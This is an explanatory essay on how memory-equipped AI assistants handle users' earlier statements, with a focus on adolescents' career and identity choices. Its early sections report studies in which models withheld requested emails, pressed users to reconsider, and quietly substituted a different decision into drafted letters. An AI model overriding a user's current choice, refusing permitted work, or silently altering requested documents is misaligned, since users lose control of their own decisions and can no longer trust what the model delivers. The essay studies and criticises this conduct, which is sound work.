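Yang also gave five of the models the requests about Alex as the first message of a new conversation. The models wrote all 130 texts, so they did not generally resist requests about rehiring or replacing Alex. They resisted only after a conversation that favored the opposite choice.

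Claude's behaviour fits lock-in best, because it resisted both reinstating Alex and ruling that out. It wrote only 2 of 30 emails offering reinstatement and 2 of 15 announcements ruling it out. It rarely refused outright, and usually withheld the text and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Kimi and GLM objected to bringing Alex back far more often than to closing the role, so their objections seem to depend on the decision itself as well as on the earlier conversation.

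The models delivered texts for 197 of the 270 requests, but 71 of those texts (36%) contained changes that nobody had requested. Fewer than half of the requests (126) therefore produced a text without unrequested changes, so the number of deliveries overstates how closely the models followed instructions. DeepSeek added apologies, self-blame or conciliatory wording to 28 of its 44 texts. Most of the unrequested changes left the main decision intact. Identifying them took some judgement, and the two AI models that checked the texts disagreed on 30 texts.

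The founder fared worse, with only 9 of the 90 replies carrying out the decision to stay private. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in the other 36, it wrote the board an email announcing a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. Yang calls this artifact substitution, because the user receives the kind of document they asked for, but with a different decision in it. GPT-5.4 did it 13 times out of 15, although its successor had delivered every text about Alex. How a model handles one reversal is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle another. The models may also have read the founder's conclusion as one more thought in an unfinished discussion, and the 130 requests without a history did not include this email.

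The wavering executive most resembles a student with doubts. Kimi delivered 8 of 15 emails after the firm history and 4 of 15 after the wavering one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini showed a clearer difference, altering 7 of 15 texts after the wavering history but only 1 of 29 after the other two. Some of those seven changes made the decision sound provisional. If assistants treat a user who has wavered before as likely to waver again, they will be least ready to act on a new decision from someone who has thought aloud about it for months.

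### Whether a picture of the user is the cause

Starting a new conversation removes the executive's past statements, but it also removes the facts of the case and the model's earlier advice. Any of these could explain the resistance. A human adviser who had spent ten rounds discussing why Alex should not return would probably also ask what had changed. Yang acknowledges that nobody has tested what the models do when the user gives a reason. The student, for example, could say that she has spent six months in a youth theatre and loved it.

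Yang had two AI models identify the reasons given in the 49 replies that withheld a text without refusing outright. The two models agreed that 44 replies cited earlier statements or commitments by the user, an executive, and that 11 generalised about the executive's patterns of behaviour; some did both. By analogy, an assistant might be more likely to remind a student that she said "I'm going to be a doctor" than to tell her that theatre is out of character for her. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its reply.

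A model could have a view based on the earlier conversation without acting on it. After each request about Alex, the executive asked whether there was anything else to consider, and the models took a position drawn from the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 answers. GPT-5.5 did so all 45 times, but it had already delivered every text. This is evidence against the idea that memory alone makes an assistant hold users to their past.

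Some of the failures may be ordinary confusion. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes experiments in which models did about 30% worse when users revealed a task over several messages instead of in one. The researchers who ran them argued that models make assumptions early and then stick to them, which a model could do without having formed any picture of the user.

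Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this kind of confusion on 414 practical tasks, such as sums and database queries. In one, a buyer who has asked for four bags considers two instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. Across eight models, average accuracy was 55.4% when nobody proposed a change, 49.9% when the user accepted one and 47.4% when the user rejected one. The models seem to have confused what the user had mentioned with what the user had decided, since a rejected change would have done no harm if they had simply favoured the original request. Claude Sonnet 5, a later model than the one in Yang's study, did about as well with accepted changes as with unchanged tasks (62% against 61%, combining its four sets of results).

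An assistant might mix an old plan with a new one in an email to the board because it is confused, but confusion can't easily explain a reply that quotes the executive's earlier words and asks the executive to reconsider the decision.

Repetition may matter too. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that a single assertion lost about 80% of its influence on small open models with each turn of a conversation. Facts about the user that had built up over several turns kept roughly three-quarters of their influence, even after Chen removed the prompt that established them. A passing remark about medicine might therefore fade within one conversation, while two years of questions about chemistry would not. But persistent memory can reintroduce the remark at the start of each new conversation, so its influence may never fade.

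### Newer models and changes nobody announces

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark dated 19 November 2026, includes two models released since Yang collected these results, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It tests a slightly different ability, noticing that a user has changed when the user doesn't say so. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Months into the conversation history, the model has to choose which of five replies would suit her now.

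The main test covered 25 older models, the best of which chose correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers fitted the user's outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models favoured the outdated preference in their errors, but only slightly. The benchmark keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so these scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions.

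The two newer models answered 200 of the questions given only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose to 49% and 69%. Telling an assistant about a change therefore helps a good deal, though GPT-6 Astra still chose the outdated reply in about a quarter of its answers.

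Assuming that a user hasn't changed is often sensible. To make their simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after planned events. Only 17.5% of the 470 events they could analyse were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. The preferences concerned everyday matters such as food and daily routines, and career plans may shift more or less easily. But if careers are similar, an assistant that concluded from one school play that a student had given up medicine would usually be wrong.

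Models also struggle when a new fact should change what they suggest. In one example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the model should recognise that cycling is no longer a good suggestion. The best model passed 55.2% of such tests. Models often found the later remark but failed to act on it, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old situation still held. The student might ask such a question herself by writing "since I'm applying for medicine" out of habit, which would give the assistant a new reason to believe she still is. Memory software can add to the problem. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), one system's answers relied on an expired preference in 51.4% of the relevant tests.

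Yang's ranking of the models may not carry over to other subjects. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how 17 chatbots responded when researchers disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined the outside help the chatbots recommended. All four Claude models were among the quickest to stop recommending it, so Claude's persistence with the executive probably does not reflect a general unwillingness to give way.

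### What people did with the reply

Yang's third study measured how people respond to these interventions. In an invented scenario, 360 American adults managed a $10,000 investment in a startup. They chose their reasons for supporting it, used an assistant to write a letter urging six potential investors to join, and sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All 360 then chose to withdraw in full, signed a statement explaining why, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted six replies for the assistant and randomly assigned each participant to receive one.

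| The assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Said at the end that they preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing that reason | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
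| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Openly opposed the decision, citing the history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Supplied a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

The quiet substitution had the largest effect on what people did. About as many participants sent a letter as when the assistant complied, but most sent one that kept the investment pending. They also rated the assistant no more likely to have questioned their decision or tried to change their mind than participants whose assistant had complied did. Unlike Swann and Hill's participants, they had no open disagreement to respond to. They could ask for changes but could not edit the letter themselves, so substitution might succeed less often with people who can edit the letter before sending it.

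When the assistant openly resisted, between 47% and 60% of participants sent the cancellation letter. Anyone who repeated the request received a faithful letter at once, so the others had either reconsidered or not bothered to ask again. Sending also fell by a similar amount when the assistant only offered a view first, which suggests that part of the drop in letters sent came from the extra step.

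Citing the participant's own history had no detectable effect beyond that of a neutral challenge. It lowered the sending rate by an estimated 8.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 25 points lower to 9 points higher, so the study can't rule out a sizeable effect. Still, an assistant with no memory that asked "Are you sure?" might discourage the student from sending her email about as much as one that quoted what she said at 15.

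Many participants went back on their decision without any pressure. When the assistant complied, 43.3% later said that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. Only seven people in this group sent nothing, so at least 19 must have sent the cancellation letter and then said that they preferred suspension. Some may have felt bound by the letter they had sent to other investors, or the scenario may have led them to a full withdrawal that they only half wanted. Letters and stated intentions evidently often differed without any substitution, which makes it harder to interpret Yang's finding that 11 of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

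The assistant's reply made some difference to what people said they wanted. Preference for suspension was 27 points higher with the substituted letter than with compliance, and 21 points higher when the assistant cited the participant's main reason. Yang asked only after participants had acted, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit the letter they had just sent. Yang also excluded 125 people recruited during a period when completion times were suspiciously short, but including them gave a similar pattern for sending.

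### From a decision to an identity

Withdrawing from an investment is very different from giving up a view of oneself. The participants were adults who had held their position for a few minutes. Yang recorded what they sent and what they said they intended, but didn't ask whether they saw themselves differently afterwards. Their confidence in their decision didn't differ detectably between the six groups. The model experiments used single long conversations, so they don't show what an assistant would do with a few notes saved two years earlier.

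Lock-in can also occur only when the user gives an instruction for the assistant to override. A student who has just begun to wonder about theatre is more likely to ask whether a drama course is worth the time than to give up a place at a medical summer school. Yang's experiments therefore apply to the end of reconsideration, when the student tries to act on a new decision. The *HorizonBench* tests, where the models' bias towards the past was small, are closer to the earlier stage, when the student has changed but hasn't said so.

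The substituted letters are the strongest support for the worry, because they could sustain an old identity without changing what the student believes. If she meant to give up her summer school place but her email only postpones it, the school will write to her next year as a future doctor, and her parents may think she still means to go. The altered email could therefore deny her, without her knowing, the support from others that Swann thought lasting change requires.

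Open resistance is less clearly harmful to a young person. If the student writes her email in excitement on the night of the school play, asking her what has changed might lead her to compare medicine and theatre properly for the first time. The same question would be an obstacle if she had already examined the decision over a year of visiting drama schools. Counting how many people send a letter doesn't distinguish between these cases.

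The nearest evidence on self-image comes from *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), in which Guo, He and Quan interviewed eight users of AI companions about what the companions remembered. One complained, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another said that a companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. Both disagreed with the label, and the second said that correcting the companion explicitly could help. Eight interviews can't show how often such labels persist, and users who had come to accept a companion's description of them would have had less reason to complain.

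## How an assistant could treat a young person's declared identity

The assistant's designers have to decide whose wishes it should follow when the student's old plan conflicts with what she wants now. At 15 she said she was going to be a doctor, and at 17 she wants to try a drama course. Her parents, who may control the memory setting on her account, still expect medicine. She also has a stake as a future adult, because she will live with the result, but nobody can yet ask her what she will want then.

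### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that other people should protect, during childhood, the choices a person will have as an adult. His essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" responded to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a court case that *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* summarises. A group of Old Order Amish challenged a state's compulsory schooling law, and the US Supreme Court sided with them. Feinberg thought the Amish were severely restricting their children's lives and careers. Justice William Douglas wrote separately that the children had a right to be heard because their future was at stake.

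Millum reconstructs Feinberg's reasoning in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Some rights, such as the right to practise a religion, belong only to people who can make their own choices. A small child can't exercise them yet, but others can violate them in advance. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cut off a two-month-old's legs would violate the right to walk down the pavement before the baby could use it. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", and together they make up the right to an open future. He based them on two values, running one's own life and finding fulfilment in it.

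On this view, neither the student at 15 nor her parents should settle her career. She doesn't have complete authority at 17 either, since she could close off medicine by dropping chemistry after one bad week.

The main difficulty is deciding how open a child's future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach maturity with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Millum shows that ordinary parents fail this standard. In one of his examples, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and a father turns down its offer to baptise his daughter. She can never join, but it seems implausible that he has violated her rights.

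Pursuing one option can also close off others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives the example of a child whose intensive musical training rules out other careers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, the philosopher Claudia Mills argues that parents can't avoid steering their children, because encouraging one option means closing down others. She would describe options as encouraged or discouraged instead of open or closed. She also objects that Feinberg values the child's future above the child's present.

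Keeping every option open can prevent commitment. A student who gave medicine, theatre and four other careers equal time might never get far enough into any of them to learn whether it suited her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Eamonn Callan's view that autonomy includes the capacity to hold to one's ends for good reasons. This view is close to Bratman's defence of plans.

Most philosophers who use Feinberg's idea adopt a moderate version, in which children should have a reasonable range of options and the skills to choose among them. Millum finds this plausible but points out that Feinberg's argument can't show which options belong in the range. He later concluded, in *No right to an open future*, that no compelling argument supports a distinctive right to an open future. He thinks whatever is sound in the idea follows from children's interests or from other accepted rights.

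The right also fits assistants poorly because they seldom remove an option. The student can still apply to drama school, whatever her assistant has stored. The assistant does affect what she notices and wants, but Millum argues that a right derived from adult autonomy doesn't cover such influence, because adults have no general right to stop others from influencing their preferences. The way someone influences them can still be wrong. Millum contrasts a car salesperson who uses hidden techniques to trigger automatic responses with one who shows how a car meets the buyer's needs. By that test, an assistant may tell the student that a hospital placement would fit the plan she mentioned at 15, but it shouldn't leave drama courses off a list because of that plan without telling her.

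### Present choice and earlier statements

Yang recommends that assistants "keep remembered history informative and the user's present choice authoritative". The student shouldn't have to correct the assistant's picture of her before it helps her do something new. If the assistant drafts an email that differs materially from what she asked for, it should point out the difference outside the draft and get her approval before she sends it.

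Millum's account of adult autonomy supports this. In his example, Amitabh refused yesterday to lend Bailu his pen and would refuse again tomorrow, but today he agrees. She may take the pen, because his current decision is the one that counts. A 17-year-old has a weaker claim than an adult. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to give a child's views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Due weight is less than full authority, but it should come close for someone a few months from adulthood who is choosing her career.

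Her parents know her far better than an assistant does, so she has good reason to talk to them, but that doesn't justify letting them write her profile. A foreclosed student has often adopted a parent's plan, so an assistant that deferred to her parents about careers could reinforce the commitment she has never examined. Parents and teenagers may also want different things from the software. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two chatbot transcripts to 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. The young people more often preferred the chatbot that talked like a friend, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the one that made clear it was a machine.

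The student's earlier wishes should override her current ones only if she asked for that in advance, as the programmer in Yang's collection of reports did by asking an assistant not to write complete code. Even then there should be limits for a minor, because societies generally don't let children make choices that would bind them as adults. If the student typed "never let me give up on medicine" at 15, the assistant could remind her of it at 17 and still write the email she asks for.

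Yang's rule gives less guidance when she hasn't made a current choice for the assistant to follow. If she asks an open question about her summer, the assistant's designers have to decide how much the old statement should shape the answer.

### Six designs compared

Suppose the student sends two messages at 17. In one she asks what to do with her summer, and in the other she asks the assistant to write an email giving up her place at a medical summer school. These are invented examples of how six designs might reply.

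| Design | "What should I do with my summer?" | "Write to the summer school and give up my place." |
|---|---|---|
| Forget identity statements | "What do you feel like doing? You could work, volunteer, travel or take a course." | It writes the email. |
| Store them with their date and any doubt | "Two years ago you said you were going to be a doctor. Should I still plan around that?" | It writes the email and adds the change to her record. |
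| Let them expire unless renewed | "My note about medicine runs out this month. Do you want to keep it?" | It writes the email and lets the note lapse. |
| Obey the request and mention the past only if asked | It gives a general list. If she adds "given what you know about me", it includes a hospital placement and explains why. | It writes the email without comment. |
| Ask whether a change is intended | It suggests a hospital placement, since she hasn't mentioned a change. | "You were keen on this in March. Do you want to give it up, or talk it over first?" |
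| Suggest alternatives | "A hospital placement would fit your plan. You could also try a youth theatre or a language course." | It writes the email and adds, "Have you thought about law?" |

Forgetting leaves her free to try on a role and drop it without having to explain herself. But the assistant then couldn't remind her of a deliberate decision, such as not to drop chemistry over one bad term. Even after forgetting what she declared, it could still infer from two years of chemistry questions that she was a science person, unless the software discarded those questions too.

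A dated note could read, "Said at 15, while asking about biology homework, that she was going to be a doctor. Hasn't said whether she considered anything else." This would stop a passing remark from looking like a settled plan, but it would also create a fuller record of a teenager's uncertainties that someone else might read. Even with such a note, the assistant might not reply carefully, since models in the *STALE* tests often found a later remark but failed to act on it.

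Letting stored plans expire protects students who change their minds without telling the assistant, but it also deletes accurate notes about students who haven't changed theirs. Suppose one student in ten silently gives up a stored plan each year (an invented figure). After one year, 90% of the notes would still be right, so deleting them all would remove nine accurate notes for every outdated one. After three years, 27% would be out of date (1 − 0.9³). Asking students each year whether they want to renew their plans would save the accurate notes, but it would also have them declare those plans again. A foreclosed student would probably say yes without thinking about it, and might feel more committed afterwards.

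Following her current request protects her decision even when the decision conflicts with the assistant's stored history. But it doesn't protect her from acting on an impulse on the night of the school play. It also means a student who is happily set on medicine has to ask before she gets suggestions that fit her plan.

Asking whether she means it could give her a useful pause. But in Yang's investment experiment, participants were less likely to send their cancellation letter even when the assistant only asked whether they wanted its view first. Of the 61 people asked, 37 chose to hear it, and 68% of those later said they preferred suspending the investment to cancelling it. Among the 24 who declined, 42% did, about the same as when the assistant simply complied. People who already had doubts may have been more likely to want advice, so this difference doesn't show that the advice changed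 anyone's mind. Yang concludes that assistants should ask only when the stakes justify it. Giving up a summer school place that she couldn't get back might qualify, but requesting a podcast about acting wouldn't.

Suggesting alternatives could help a foreclosed student most, because she may never have encountered any. The Decision Lab's *Insulating Youth Development From Algorithmic Narrowing*, an article from a behavioural science consultancy, proposes that chatbots offer young people several paths, each labelled with what it might provide, such as belonging, growth or creativity, and none presented as the best. It also suggests varying the results, so that a student who asks which career suits her best sees several fields. The article cites a study of a system called Choicemates, in which people facing unfamiliar decisions preferred to hear several perspectives at once. This preference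 doesn't show that they would explore more widely afterwards.

The drawback is that designers decide which alternatives to show and what counts as growth. The Decision Lab warns that this could become "guided conformity" unless designers test their labels with young people from different backgrounds. Showing more options could also make things worse for a student who already reconsiders the same choice every week.

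These designs can be combined, because some are rules about what to store and others are rules about how to reply. The most promising combination is a dated note that the assistant uses openly. If the student asks about the summer, it might reply, "You told me at 15 that you were going to be a doctor. If that still holds, a hospital placement would help. If you'd rather start fresh, here are four other ideas." The student can see why medicine is on the list and can ignore it. If she asks for the email, the assistant would write it, checking with her once beforehand only if she couldn't recover the place. None of the studies described here tested this combination with adolescents, so the case for it rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

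### What the guidance for adolescents covers

The most detailed expert guidance is *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis about human-like chatbots and users aged 13 to 18. It draws on consultations with researchers and companies, a two-day workshop and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum. Several of its recommendations are relevant to the risk that software might turn a passing feeling into a statement about a young person's character, although it doesn't warn of that risk.

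It asks developers to collect and keep as little data as possible, to avoid unnecessary sensitive inferences, and to give adolescents controls they can understand. It lists turning exploratory use into "persistent data extraction" among the most serious risks. It also says that adolescents need room to form views and revise them through feedback, disagreement and uncertainty. In the student's case, these principles favour storing less about who she is and making what is stored easy to change. They don't specify how long a note about medicine should last or when an assistant may mention it.

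Workshop participants agreed on firm limits for chatbots with users under 18. One is that chatbots shouldn't agree so consistently that approval replaces the feedback young people need. Another is that chatbots should be cautious when they have little context. That would apply to a career plan mentioned only in one sentence of a homework chat.

In one exercise, participants compared two replies to a teenager who had quarrelled with a jealous friend. Both gave nearly the same practical advice, but one added sympathy, an invented past and an invitation to keep planning together, and participants consistently judged it riskier. By the same reasoning, "I've known you for two years, and you're a scientist at heart" would be worse than "You told me at 15 that you were a science person", even if both led to the same suggestion. Neugnot-Cerioli presents these limits on assistants' replies as expert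 judgement, not as proof of long-term effects.

The American Psychological Association's health advisory of June 2025 defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25, according to EducationHQ, so the student would still count as an adolescent at medical or drama school. The UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025) reports that the advisory asks developers to prioritise features that protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real-world relationships. Gallagher's *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (2025) quotes the advisory's warning that young people are likely to place heightened trust in AI characters, particularly those presented as friends or mentors. These points apply to stored identities only indirectly, for example if a student takes a label the assistant has remembered as a mentor's judgement.

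Other sources also focus mainly on relationships. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by researchers who see possible benefits for emotional development but fear that teenagers who rely on chatbots will miss chances to learn relationship skills. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a supplementary report on companionship and minors from Virginia's state commission on technology, introduces the policy issues in terms of emotional and relational harms.

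The company rules described earlier, such as ChatGPT's parental controls and Character.AI's age limit, affect whether a chatbot can store a teenager's remark or talk to her at all. Neither those rules nor the expert recommendations above cover what the chatbot should do with "I'm going to be a doctor" two years after she said it.

*“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, comes closest to stating the worry. It asserts that users are more likely to keep their views than to question them when an assistant remembers past conversations. It does not test this claim, which isn't specific to adolescents.

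### The risk of questioning too much

An assistant designed to prevent foreclosure could go too far by questioning every declaration. Suppose a devout 16-year-old asks for help planning her meals during a religious fast, and the assistant asks whether she has considered other faiths. She didn't ask to discuss her beliefs. Her religion is part of her life now, whether or not she keeps it, which is the point of Mills's objection that Feinberg gives too little weight to a child's present.

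Millum discusses a child of atheist parents who wants to attend a church meeting. One defender of the open future argues that the parents should allow this because it protects the child's later choices. Millum thinks respect for what the child values now could justify the same answer. That respect would also protect the girl who is fasting, even though her request does not widen her options.

An assistant could question some sexual orientations more than others. If a boy says he is gay and asks how to tell a friend, an assistant might reply that many people his age are still exploring. It would be unlikely to say that to a boy who mentions his girlfriend. Designers could check for this bias by changing only the identity in a request and comparing the replies. A clinician quoted by the Child Mind Institute thinks talking to a bot can let a teenager explore identity issues without risking rejection,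 a benefit the gay boy would lose if the assistant doubted what he said about himself.

Career plans come with deadlines, entry requirements and work that a student can try for a week. An assistant can reasonably mention that dropping chemistry would rule out most medical schools. Being gay or religious doesn't involve applying in the same way, and an assistant can usually answer a question without settling whether a student is either. But a vocation can also be a religious commitment. A student who feels called to become a nun and asks for help writing to a convent may reasonably resent getting a list of other careers.

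Questioning young people's commitments might not lead them to explore alternatives. If they react as the adults in Swann's experiments did, an assistant that challenged everyone could make those who were already certain more so, and steer those who were unsure towards whatever its questions implied. The assistant would have better grounds for raising alternatives with a student who wonders aloud whether she still wants to be a doctor, because she has raised the doubt herself.
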